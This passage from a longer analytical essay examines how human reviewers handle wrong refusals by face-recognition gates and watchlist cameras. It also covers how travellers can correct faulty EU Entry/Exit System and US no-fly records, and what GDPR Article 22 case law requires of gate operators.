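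The risk of punishment can bias an officer towards refusal. If he admits an impostor, his manager may hear of it, but the manager seldom hears of a genuine traveller who went home. A wrong refusal therefore does the officer himself almost no harm, so if he applies the rule for when a flag justifies a refusal to his own interests, the slightest doubt is enough for him to refuse. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people who have to file a report after an override may let a wrong result stand if they doubt they could justify changing it. An operator can remove this bias by requiring the same short record whichever way the officer decides. It can then judge him on whether he followed the procedure, regardless of what the traveller later turns out to have done.

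### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People tend to underestimate how hard it is to match a stranger's face to a photograph, because most can recognise a friend even in a bad one. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested staff at the Sydney Passport Office whose job includes this comparison. In the first test, 34 students approached the desks of 30 officers. Each officer saw a photograph on a laptop for ten seconds and decided whether it showed the student in front of them. The officers rejected 6 per cent of the valid photos and accepted 14 per cent of the photos that showed somebody else.

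The conditions were easier than at a real counter, because the valid photos were only a few days old and the researchers had chosen each lookalike from at most 17 students of the same sex. Two years later, 27 officers and 38 untrained students compared new photographs with two-year-old ones and with pictures from official identity documents. Participants were right only 70.9 per cent of the time when both pictures showed the same person, and 89.4 per cent of the time when they showed different people. The officers took longer than the students but were more accurate in only one of the four kinds of comparison. Hanneke's passport photo is nine years old, so this second test is closer to her case, and a careful officer could easily reject her too.

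On a third, standardised test, the officers scored 79.2 per cent, against 81.3 per cent for the general population. Years of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests, and White and colleagues suggest that officers learn little from experience because they rarely find out whether they were right. Some officers made no errors, while others scored below 70 per cent on a test where guessing would give 50. The researchers therefore recommend selecting staff for this ability.

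Other groups do better. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite a study in which German passport officers beat novices, although officers with longer service did worse. They also report that forensic facial examiners, who compare faces feature by feature, reliably outperform novices. But Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) point out in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* that an examiner may have weeks or months for a case. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that examiners also become less accurate when they see faces for two seconds instead of thirty.

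"Super-recognisers" have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. Stantić, Pounder and colleagues (2025), in *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance*, found that they also do better on separate tests of perceiving, remembering and matching faces. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, invited the whole Berlin police force of about 18,000 to take part in tests. Of the 270 officers who completed all of them, 68 met the criteria for super-recognisers on three laboratory tests. As a group, these 68 did better on all five further tests, which used real police material, but the laboratory tests only weakly predicted how well individual officers would do on that material. An operator selecting reviewers should therefore test applicants on pictures from its own gate.

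### How a displayed result changes the comparison

The officer at desk 4 may already know what the machine decided. Howard and colleagues gave 376 volunteers a paper booklet with twelve difficult pairs of faces to compare. A control group saw the faces without labels. For the others, the booklet labelled each pair "same person" or "different people" and attributed the labels to a computer or to a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

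| What volunteers saw | Same-person pairs they accepted | Different-person pairs they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Label "same person" | 72% | 25% |
| No label | 70% | 19% |
| Label "different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels changed how much similarity people required before they answered "same person". They did not make people worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, as a distraction from the faces would have, and overall accuracy stayed between 73 and 75 per cent. A red light can therefore make an attentive officer stricter, and telling him to look more carefully may not correct this. Labels from a human source had the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

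Background information has a similar effect. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), participants compared a perpetrator's face with three possible matches. They rated a candidate as more similar when told that the software had given that person a high score or that the person had committed similar crimes, although the researchers had assigned both details at random. None of the candidates was the perpetrator, but 74 per cent of participants picked one in the task with scores and 57 per cent did in the task with criminal histories. A shop's alert should therefore show staff the two pictures before the accusation.

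A reviewer who defers to the machine lets through fewer of the travellers whom the gate wrongly refused. Let a be the share of genuine travellers whom a reviewer recognises when judging alone, and s the share of cases in which the reviewer just repeats the machine's answer. In a simple model, the reviewer lets through 100 × a × (1 − s) of every 100 wrongly refused travellers.

| Accuracy when judging alone | Share of cases in which the reviewer follows the machine | Rescued of 100 |
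|---|---|---|
| 85% | none | 85 |
| 85% | one third | 57 |
| 85% | 45% | 47 |
| 71% | none | 71 |
| 71% | one third | 47 |

A mediocre reviewer who judges independently rescues 71 people, while a good reviewer who follows the machine a third of the time rescues 57.

The experiments give very different values for s. In Howard and colleagues' study, a wrong "different people" label cut the acceptance of genuine pairs from 70 to 66 per cent, equivalent to following the label in about 6 per cent of cases. Hua and colleagues found far more deference. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants gave an answer, saw the result of a simulated face recognition system, then gave a final answer. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 31 per cent of its initial level for pairs shown for ten seconds and by about 45 per cent for the others. That estimate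 rests on only two system errors in each time condition. The participants also had good reason to defer, since they knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time and the faces had left the screen before its result appeared. An officer who has heard only a vendor's accuracy figure is probably in a similar position.

Deferring to the system helped Hua's participants overall. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 per cent to 78.9 per cent because the system was usually right, and accepting all its answers would have raised it further. At Hanneke's lane, however, about 98 per cent of red lights stop genuine travellers, so officers there need to know that figure more than the software's overall accuracy.

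The wording on the screen also matters. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes experiments in which participants generally did better on pairs labelled "unresolved" than on pairs with a wrong label. When a score falls just below the cut-off, a lane that displays "compare by hand" gives the officer less to contradict than one that displays "no match".

Staff at a watchlist camera have to catch false matches, which are harder to spot when the cut-off for a match is strict. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, 801 untrained people each judged twelve pairs of good-quality portraits without seeing any algorithm's result. Nine of the pairs were false matches by a commercial algorithm. Reviewers missed under 10 per cent of the false matches that occur only at loose cut-offs and about 21 per cent of those that pass much stricter ones. Their miss rates also differed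 almost twofold depending on which of four similarly accurate algorithms had produced the false matches.

A strict cut-off still lets fewer false matches through in total. In a million comparisons between strangers, a cut-off with a false match rate of one in 100,000 produces ten false matches, of which these reviewers would miss about two. A rate of one in 1,000 produces a thousand, of which they would miss at least 80. The same reviewers accepted only 67 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person. The researchers had picked difficult pairs, and reviewers who see mostly false matches may come to expect them, but the result suggests that operators cannot rely on a quick glance to identify genuine travellers whom the gate has refused.

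### Whether requiring a human makes a bad system acceptable

Many laws require human involvement to guard against automated errors. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, others preserve officials' discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human review. Green objects that most research finds that people cannot do what these policies require. People follow wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm often make them trust it more, even when it is wrong. Police officers in London, for example, judged live face recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

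Green's second objection is that the rules do harm by making a bad system look safe. An agency can praise its software as better than people and, when critics point to its errors, reply that people check it. Frontline staff then take the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face match, the police chief blamed careless investigators, although he had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Sainsbury's and Facewatch also attributed wrongful ejections to staff. Such blame may not make staff more careful. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on supervising a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had contributed less to a crash.

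Sterz and colleagues accept much of the evidence but reject the conclusion that oversight cannot work. They cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors, and argue that researchers can identify what helps, such as training that includes deliberate system errors, well-designed jobs and protection from conflicting duties. Green had already argued that training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines without eliminating it. He also sees a contradiction in choosing software because it outperforms people and then asking people to check its work.

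That contradiction is less serious at a passport lane than in the courtrooms that provide much of Green's evidence. A judge who sees a defendant's risk score cannot look up whether the defendant will reoffend. The officer at desk 4 can ask Hanneke for her driving licence, so he doesn't have to evaluate the software. Staff at a shop door can check a match in the same way, but they can't find out whether a man paid for his cat treats three weeks ago. If the watchlist entry is false, their check only makes the decision look careful.

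Even perfect oversight would not have helped Kelly Conlon, whom Radio City Music Hall turned away under its owner's rule against certain lawyers. Green argues that oversight cannot fix a system with an unjust purpose, and so wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before they adopt it. They would also have to show evidence that the planned human checks work. Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much causal power or knowledge is enough, so an operator could claim to meet their conditions without testing anything. Green's evidence requirement would prevent this. A gate operator that already sends colleagues with old passport photos through the lane to measure how long the desk takes could also count how many of them the desk staff admit after the gate wrongly refuses them.

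### Ways to organise an override

| Design | What happens at the gate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first | The officer records an answer before the screen shows the machine's result | Laboratory tests: people still switch to wrong results |
| Two independent reviewers | Each answers without seeing the other's answer | Experiments with pairs, and use in supermarkets: fewer errors, but some remain |
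| Different kind of evidence | The officer asks for another document or puts a question | Proven for fever, with a contact thermometer; only a proposal for face matching |
| Scripted, private approach | An employee asks the shopper for a word at the service desk and accuses her of nothing | Only a proposal |
| Known false alerts | A colleague plays the wrongly flagged visitor | Feedback training brings modest gains; planted alerts at gates are only a proposal |
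| Remote review by video | A reviewer elsewhere sees the person and can open the gate | Only a proposal for gates; laboratory tests cover the comparison of photos |

Green counts judging first among the promising ideas because it has improved results in other tasks. Hua's participants judged first, but many still gave up correct answers. They switched to the system's wrong answer in 33 per cent of cases when their first answer had been a guess, but in only 7 per cent when they had been certain. The first answer protects the traveller better if it affects the decision. For instance, if the officer first answers "same person", the procedure could let him open the barrier unless he finds a specific reason not to. A traveller's arrival at the desk can also reveal the machine's result to the officer. In the earlier example, though, 600 of the 700 people at the desk had come because the camera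 got no usable picture, so if the screen doesn't show which group a traveller belongs to, the officer can infer little about her face from her arrival.

An operator with two reviewers must decide what happens when they disagree. Suppose each recognises 85 per cent of genuine travellers and their errors are independent. If either reviewer may clear a traveller, they clear about 98 of 100 genuine travellers, but if both must agree, they clear only 72. Real errors overlap, so the true figures lie closer together. At a border lane the first rule is better for genuine travellers, while a shop should require both reviewers to confirm a match before anyone approaches a customer. Howard and colleagues' experiment also suggests that a second reviewer who has seen a colleague's verdict will lean towards it, which matters for the two-person verification that EU law requires for some face searches.

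In the New Zealand supermarket trial, two trained employees had to agree on a match, but staff still approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those people to leave, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology*. That is about one wrong approach for every 134 of the 1,208 confirmed alerts. The rate per approach was higher if staff did not approach everyone they had confirmed.

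Asking for different evidence has the best rationale because it can help both the genuine traveller and the operator. If officers accept 14 per cent of impostors, as in Sydney, they would admit about 100 of the roughly 715 that the hypothetical passport lane stops each year. Looking at the same photo again would do little to reduce that number. A driving licence with a more recent picture might help, as might a question whose answer is not in the passport, although a man travelling on his brother's passport could answer many questions about his brother. Staff also need permission to accept what they are shown. At the Rotorua supermarket, employees disregarded the identification that Te Ani Solomon offered.

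A private approach reduces the harm when the check is wrong, though it doesn't make the check more accurate. An employee who has only asked a customer "could you help me with something at the desk?" can compare the pictures again and apologise without other customers learning that he suspected her of theft. The script should also give him a way to end the conversation, because he may find it hard to back down once he has made an accusation.

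Planted alerts would show the operator how many errors its staff catch and give staff the feedback that the Sydney officers lacked. They would do less to keep staff vigilant. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when these made up 10 per cent of the total, but a quarter when they made up half. At the passport lane, with two impostors among 100 genuine travellers, adding ten staged impostors a day would raise the share of impostors only to about 11 per cent. Other employees should play the people flagged, so that no real customer is falsely accused for a test.

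A reviewer could work by video at gates and login pages that have no staff. Earlier research cited by White and colleagues found that matching a live person to a photo is no easier than matching two photos, so a remote reviewer may compare faces almost as well as one who is present. The remote reviewer can't handle the passport but can ask the person to turn towards the light, which Uber's three reviewers could not do with Manjang's dark selfie. The reviewer also needs a control that opens the barrier, because otherwise Hanneke still has to wait for an officer to reach her lane.

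## Correcting the record behind a refusal

When a gate refuses someone because of a face-matching error, an officer can usually solve the problem by opening the barrier. If the gate recognised the right person but the stored data are wrong, an override helps only once, because the next gate reads the same entry and refuses them again. This happened at British eGates to EU nationals whose old immigration entries were still in the ministry's systems. A lasting remedy has to correct the record, which may belong to an authority in another country.

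### How the Entry/Exit System counts days

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) covers the Schengen area, 29 European countries that have largely abolished checks at their shared borders. Visitors from outside the EU may normally spend up to 90 days there in any 180-day period. Officers used to stamp passports on entry and exit and count the days between the stamps. The EES started to replace the stamps on 12 October 2025 and has been in full operation since 10 April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Missing EU Exit Records Can Make Schengen Stays Appear Longer* (2026).

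*Regulation (EU) 2017/2226 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), published on the EU's legal site, EUR-Lex, governs the system. Officers create a file for each visitor with a name, passport details and a facial photograph, plus four fingerprints if the visitor does not need a visa. They add the date, time and place of every entry and exit, and a calculator works out how many days the visitor has left. If the permitted stay runs out and the file contains no exit, the system flags the record and adds the person to a list of overstayers, which border, visa and immigration authorities can consult. The database does not distinguish people who stayed illegally from people whose departure was not recorded.

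In the table, an invented visitor arrives in Portugal on 10 May and flies home on 14 May, but her exit is not recorded. She then visits France from 10 to 14 October. The calculator is assumed to keep counting from the May entry.

| Date | Days she has really spent in the area in the last 180 | Days the system counts |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May, flies home | 5 | 5 |
| 7 August, at home | 5 | 90 |
| 8 August, at home | 5 | 91, so she is now an overstayer |
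| 14 October, leaves France | 10 | 158 |

The faulty record also lasts longer than a correct one. The system deletes the record of an ordinary trip three years after the exit, but keeps a record with no exit for five years after the permitted stay ends.

### Jojo Moyes at Marseille airport

The best-known case is that of the British novelist Jojo Moyes, which the consumer organisation Which? reported on 10 November 2026. According to Pasola's *Flawed EU border checks threaten author Jojo Moyes with two-year travel ban*, a border guard at Marseille airport stopped Moyes in October on her way home from a five-day trip. She had spent 23 days in Europe in the previous six months, but the system had no record of her leaving Portugal in May. A senior officer warned her that she would risk a €10,000 fine and a two-year ban if she returned before the record was corrected. EconoTimes notes that Which?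 did not report either penalty being imposed.

Dozens of other readers told Which? similar stories. One reader's elderly parents decided never to travel to Europe again after the system failed to record their exits through Bilbao. Another spent two hours in detention at the border between Serbia and Romania because nobody had logged their entry at Folkestone, where French officers check passengers before they go through the Channel Tunnel. At Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, an officer told a man that the eGates had rejected him because he had several EES accounts and the gates could not tell which one to query.

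Britain's Foreign Office updated its travel advice on 11 August to reflect the problem, and Travelling for Business' *EES 90-day limit errors leave business travellers proving EU exits* (2026) reports that it tells people to carry evidence of when they last left. In early December, Rowland's *We've been wrongly flagged in France as 90-day EES overstayers* (2026) described Britons facing fines and entry bans over incorrect records. Few people write to a newspaper or consumer group, and those who do are self-selected, so these reports show what kinds of error occur but not how often.

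### Why exits go missing

Missing exit records were a problem before the EES. When officers still stamped passports, The Independent's *Foreign Office warns Britons visiting EU to check passport stamps* warned that a traveller without an exit stamp could be refused entry on the next trip. A traveller could check her passport before leaving the airport and ask for a missing stamp, but she cannot see whether an officer has saved an electronic record.

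Long queues made it easier to lose a record. According to Which?'s *Border control chaos*, officers at Porto and Lisbon temporarily suspended EES checks because of the queues, and Greece suspended them for British passport holders. Emerging Europe's *Border line* reports that the system crashed repeatedly at Lisbon and Gran Canaria and that officers went back to stamping by hand. Until 6 September, countries could stop live checks, stamp passports and upload the data later, according to Which?'s *Entry/Exit System update*. A crossing can be lost or entered under the wrong date during the later upload. Nine countries, including France, Germany and Portugal, may have continued to suspend checks after that deadline.

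The Schengen Borders Code, the EU's general rulebook for its external borders, requires officers to record every crossing, by hand if necessary, even when they relax the checks. But it also says that checks on people entering should take priority over checks on people leaving. If staff follow that order when they are short of time, they are more likely to miss an exit than an entry, and a missed exit makes a visitor appear to have overstayed.

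Moyes left Portugal in May, by which time officers at Portuguese airports had paused EES checks. The connection is plausible, but Which? did not establish that queues caused the errors or what went wrong in her case.

A visitor can end up with two files if an officer skips the search for an existing one or the search misses it. The regulation requires officers to search before they create a new file, using face or fingerprint if the name and passport number find nothing. When there are two files, the entry may be in one and the exit in the other, so the first shows a stay that never ended. The Dutch border police, the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, confirm in *Incorrect or missing registration in the Entry/Exit System (EES)* that duplicate files and missing crossings occur and can cause eGates to refuse people.

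Some people should not be in the system at all, including foreigners who hold Spanish residence cards. Citizens Advice Spain reports that officers have taken biometric data from some of them by mistake. If an officer also records a cardholder's return home as a tourist's entry, the count of her days in the country will pass 90 while she is living at home.

### The Commission's response and the missing error rate

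In May 2026, the European Commission told the Portuguese news agency Lusa that countries could temporarily use manual registration and stamps if the Entry/Exit System failed, and that they had to deploy enough border guards to keep crossings smooth. The Portugal News (2026) also reports the Commission's figures of nearly 66 million entries and exits recorded since October 2025 and more than 32,000 refusals of entry, over 800 of them for people identified as security threats. A Commission official had earlier told the European Parliament that the system flagged more than 4,000 overstayers in its first four months, according to IMI Daily's *EU's Entry/Exit System Catches 4,000 Overstayers in First Four Months* (2026).

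These figures do not show how many of the flagged overstayers had left on time. Roughly 33 million of the 66 million crossings would have been exits. If officers had missed only one exit in 10,000, about 3,300 people would have been wrongly recorded as overstayers. That rate is hypothetical, and the crossings and flags were counted over different periods, but a tiny error rate could account for a large share of the 4,000 flags.

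The regulation requires national data protection authorities to publish each year how many corrections travellers requested and how many were made, so some data will eventually be available. The figures will miss travellers who don't know about an error or give up on correcting it, but many successful requests in one country would be evidence of a fault at its borders.

### Whom to ask and how long it takes

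Travellers can first check their own status with an EU online tool that takes a passport number and returns the number of days left in their allowance. Frommer's *Europe's New Entry/Exit System Could Ban and Fine You* explains how to use it to check whether an exit was logged. The tool uses a copy of the EES data that the system refreshes once a day, so it repeats any error in the record. If a traveller came home last month and her allowance is still shrinking, she can tell before her next border check that her exit is missing from the record.

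The regulation allows her to send a request for correction to the competent authority of any participating country, and sets these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The country that received the request checks the record, if it can do so alone | 30 days from the request |
| If it cannot, it contacts the country that made the entry | 7 days |
| The country that made the entry checks it | 30 days from that contact |
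| One of the two countries replies to the traveller | 45 days from the request |
| It confirms the correction in writing, or refuses and gives its reasons in writing | Without delay |

National authorities give narrower advice. The Marechaussee directs travellers to the country of their latest entry or exit, according to EconoTimes, while *Rights of persons whose data is processed*, from Poland's data protection authority (UODO), names the country of destination. A traveller whose exit from Portugal is missing from the record and who plans a holiday in Poland could receive three different answers about where to apply. Portugal is probably the best choice because it holds the airport logs, but the regulation does not let another country refuse her request for that reason.

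A country can even correct another country's entry. If France has evidence that a Portuguese record is wrong and can verify this without consulting Portugal, it must correct the record itself. The system logs the change and France becomes responsible for it. An officer at Marseille who is shown a convincing boarding pass could therefore start the correction at once, as long as his colleagues allow him the time and access.

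### What counts as proof without stamps

The Borders Code allows, but does not require, the authorities to presume that a traveller has overstayed if the system has no record of her exit. She can rebut the presumption "by any means" with credible evidence, such as transport tickets or proof that she was outside the area. The authorities must then add the date and place of the crossing to the system.

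This rule predates the EES, but travellers used to hold an official record themselves, in the form of a passport stamp. Now the record is in the database, and a traveller has to disprove it with private papers that she had no reason to keep. An electronic boarding pass may disappear from her phone after the flight, and it shows a booking rather than a crossing. Someone who drove home through the Channel Tunnel may have only a booking for the car on the shuttle train. Card payments, a work rota or a doctor's appointment at home can help, but they also reveal much more about her life than a stamp did.

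Under the old system, a traveller could also carry a correction with her to every later border. A collection of national practices published by UDI, Norway's immigration directorate, shows that if a traveller proved a crossing afterwards, German officers confirmed it with a stamp in the passport or, exceptionally, a handwritten note that the date "has been proved retroactively". In the EES, a traveller who obtains a correction gets a letter, but the next officer relies on the database.

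The evidence required depends on the country. According to Frommer's, Portuguese officials told Which? that they needed a lawyer-certified copy of Moyes's passport and proof of her exit, such as boarding cards. Moyes hired an immigration lawyer. The Marechaussee asks for a passport copy and supporting evidence such as a ticket. Under the regulation, a request should contain only the minimum information needed to identify the applicant, who may have to give fingerprints only if there are substantive doubts about her identity. Requiring a certified copy seems to go beyond what that rule was meant to allow, and it makes the traveller pay a lawyer for a correction that is free in principle.

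### Travelling before the correction

Neither the regulation nor the Borders Code gives someone the right to travel while her request is open. She can bring her evidence, but the officer may not accept it. The presumption and its rebuttal concern people "present on the territory", which fits Moyes, who was leaving France, better than someone who has just landed.

If the officer refuses her entry, he must give her a standard form with the precise reasons and a list of contacts who can help her find a representative. The refusal takes effect at once, and an appeal does not suspend it. The officer also records the refusal in the EES, where it normally stays for three years. One missing exit record has now led to a flag, a place on the overstayer list and a refusal, and visa officers can see all three. If she wins the appeal, the country that refused her must correct the data.

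Travellers can also go to court if a country refuses a correction or misses the deadline. They bring the case in that country, where the data protection authority must remain available to help. In Denmark, for example, they can first complain to the Danish Data Protection Agency. The regulation separately guarantees a judicial remedy to people placed on the overstayer list by mistake.

These rights are hard to use. In *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Karaiskou and Vavoula examine two related EU systems, one for visas and one for travel authorisations. They argue that the remedies may look complete on paper but prove insufficient, partly because people outside the EU struggle to get information or specialised legal help. They do not cover the EES, but a British pensioner whose exit from Bilbao was not recorded faces the same obstacles, and a lawsuit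 in Spain would cost her far more than a cancelled holiday.

### The American redress number

Since 2007, anyone who has had trouble at a US airport or border has been able to apply to a central office, the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which passes the case to the agency that holds the data. The applicant gets a redress control number to enter when booking a flight. The TSA compares passengers' names and dates of birth with its lists, and the number helps it tell the applicant from a listed person with a similar name.

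The programme handles thousands of applications a year. The department has said that about 98 per cent of applicants have no connection with the terrorist watchlist. For most of them the redress number is a sensible remedy, because their data were never wrong and there is no entry to correct. It also works at every airline. Airlines used to check passengers against their own copies of the list, so a correction had to reach each of them, but by late 2010 the TSA had taken over the checks for all airlines. However, innocent travellers have to remember the number for every booking, and the listed person's entry stays as it is.

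The procedure worked much worse for people who were actually on the No Fly List, which bars them from boarding aircraft. For years they received a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on it and gave no reasons. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2014 that appeals had taken an average of 276 days over the three preceding fiscal years, although the government had promised in its letters to answer within 60 days.

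Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents, including the Marine Corps veteran Ayman Latif, sued over the procedure for contesting placement on the No Fly List. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that the procedure violated their right to due process because they could not answer reasons they did not know. The government then told seven of them that they were not on the list. Under the revised procedure, citizens and permanent residents who have been denied boarding, but not foreign visitors, can learn whether they are listed, ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons and respond to it. The head of the TSA makes the final decision. The government may still withhold some or all of the reasons on security grounds. A federal appeals court upheld the procedure in 2019.

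Yonas Fikre, a US citizen on the No Fly List, said that FBI agents had questioned him in Sudan and offered to help get him off the list if he became an informant. He sued, and in 2016 the government removed him from the list and asked the courts to dismiss the case because he could now fly. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the case could continue. The government had promised only not to relist him based on the information it then had, which left open whether it would relist him for the same conduct in the future. A person removed without explanation cannot know whether the same error will put them back on the list.

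Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, was on the US no-fly list because an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form in 2004. Officials soon cleared her to fly, but she lost her visa and could not return to the United States. After a trial nine years later, the judge ordered the government to correct the error in all its databases and certify that it had done so. He compared wrong watchlist data to a bad credit report that never goes away.

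### What a correction procedure needs

Ibrahim's judgment states the most important requirement, that a correction must reach every place that holds the data. The simplest way to do this is to keep one record that all gates consult live. The EES mostly works like this. When a country erases data, the central system informs all the others and takes the person off the overstayer list. But each country may also keep a national file of the text data it entered, and an officer who consults an old copy will repeat the error. An operator should therefore list every system that receives a copy, send each one the correction and close the case only when all have confirmed it. The same applies to shops that share a watchlist.

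The person also needs a way to travel or be served while the claim is open. A border authority could mark the disputed record "exit contested, evidence received" and make that note visible at every gate. It could also give the traveller a reference number, as DHS TRIP does, but from the first day. The risk is small, since she has a return ticket and has only been accused of staying too long. Some real overstayers would claim an error to get one more holiday, so the note should expire when the authority decides the claim, and a person whose claim proves false should not get another note.

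Claimants should not have to supply much more personal data than the operator already has. The border authority has Moyes's face, fingerprints and passport number, so a certified copy adds little. Facewatch raises the same problem when it asks shoppers who want to clear their names for a passport, although a shop starts with less information. When an exit is missing from the record, the only new fact the authority needs is the date, and it could often ask the airline for that itself.

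The record may already contain some of the evidence needed to correct it. Moyes's file was missing an exit in May, but she later arrived in France, so she must have left in between. Software could find every file with two consecutive entries and send it to a person before the traveller reaches a gate. In Moyes's case, this check would prove that the authority's record is incomplete, but not when she left, since she might have overstayed until September.

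Once a traveller has given a plausible account of her departure with one supporting document, the authority should have to show that she stayed, because a missing exit record can be weak evidence. Let m be the share of departures that nobody records and o the share of visitors who overstay. When both are small, about m / (m + o) of overstay flags are wrong. If officers miss one exit in 1,000 and one visitor in 1,000 overstays, half the flags are wrong. If officers miss only one exit in 10,000 and the overstay rate is the same, about 9 per cent are wrong. An authority that does not know its own m cannot claim that a missing exit is strong evidence of an overstay.

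Governments will object that people who overstay leave few traces, so the authority could rarely prove its case. That is a good reason to keep requiring an explanation from someone found in the area months after her permitted stay ended, but a much weaker reason to require one from a traveller at an airport who has evidence that she was at home between trips.

A correction should also repair the cause of the error. In its guidance on biometric data, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner gives the example of a shopper who asks for a correction after a watchlist camera flags her. If the shop enrolled the wrong person, it has to remove her biometric data from the list. If the camera confused her with someone else, the list has none of her data to delete. The shop should instead consider adding a note about past false matches to the other person's entry, for staff to see at the next alert, or replacing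 a poor enrolled photo with a better one. It should also consider reviewing its cut-off for a match and how staff check alerts. In another example, a company's gate keeps rejecting an employee because her enrolled photo is poor, so the company deletes the old data and enrols her again from a new photo.

The guidance treats each request as a sign of a fault that may affect others. If the Portuguese authorities applied it to the EES, a missing exit from Lisbon in May would lead them to check the records of the other passengers who left through the same lanes that day, without waiting for them to complain.

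Finally, the operator should pay for the harm. Under the regulation, anyone who suffers material or immaterial damage from an unlawful operation or a breach of the regulation's rules is entitled to compensation from the responsible country, unless that country proves that it was not responsible in any way. The claim follows that country's national law, so the traveller may again need a foreign lawyer. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020) that Muslim men who said agents had put them on the No Fly List for refusing to become informants could seek damages from those agents personally. Lower courts later held the agents immune. Fixed sums for a missed flight, a night in a hotel and a lawyer's letter would spare both sides most of this litigation and make the authority pay for every exit it fails to record.

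## What the law requires of the operator

The Entry/Exit System has its own rules on correction and compensation. Most gates have no such law, so their operators must work out which general rules on data protection and AI apply. In Europe, which rules apply depends on whether the machine in effect decides alone, how seriously the refusal affects the person, and whether the software counts as high-risk AI. European legislators changed or postponed several of these rules in 2026 and had not settled others as of December.

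### Decisions that rest solely on a machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An operator that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own safeguards.

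Most of the gates in the earlier sections face a stricter test because they use health data or biometric data that identify a person, which are "special categories" under the GDPR. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Consent is hard to rely on when the gate is the only way in. In June 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ordered the town of Lisses to stop using thermal cameras in its schools. Pupils who refused the check could not go to class, so their consent was not free.

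The EU Court of Justice has extended Article 22 further than its wording suggests. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after Germany's largest credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that it had only prepared the decision and that the lender had made it. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency would not have to explain the score to the woman, and the lender would be unable to. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that binds the operator even if nobody invokes it.

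In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the software had actually applied to their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving a formula or describing every step would not. Hanneke Bruin, for example, might be told that a picture taken in even light would probably have passed. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's, so a vendor's confidentiality clause does not settle whether a refused person gets an explanation.

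### When a guard follows the alert

Posting a guard at the door does not take the gate outside Article 22 if the guard's involvement is only token, according to 2018 guidelines from the European data protection authorities. The guard must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had shut out for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

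Neither that judgment nor *SCHUFA* sets a percentage. At the invented passport lane, officers who check properly admit nearly all of the 100 genuine travellers whom the gate rejects each day, so they do not draw strongly on the red light. A shop whose staff eject 98 of every 100 flagged customers looks much more like the German lender. That rate alone proves little, because staff will also agree with alerts that are right. But the shop would need other evidence that its staff can disagree with the system, such as how they respond to false alerts planted as a test. If staff cannot disagree, the company that produces the alerts may be making the decision in the sense of *SCHUFA*, and would then owe the shopper an explanation too.

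The refusal must also be serious enough. The 2018 guidelines count refused admission to a country as a legal effect. A worker who loses a day's pay because of a thermal camera would probably have a good case as well. A shopper's case is less clear. Missing one visit to a supermarket may not be significant enough, but a ban from most of the discount shops in her district is much more likely to count.

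The red light in Hanneke's lane only sends her to an officer, who by law decides whether she may pass, so the machine has made no decision that she could contest. If no officer is at the desk until her flight has left, the machine has in practice made the decision, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on such a case.

### Negotiations over Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would have replaced people's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which operators may make them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban.

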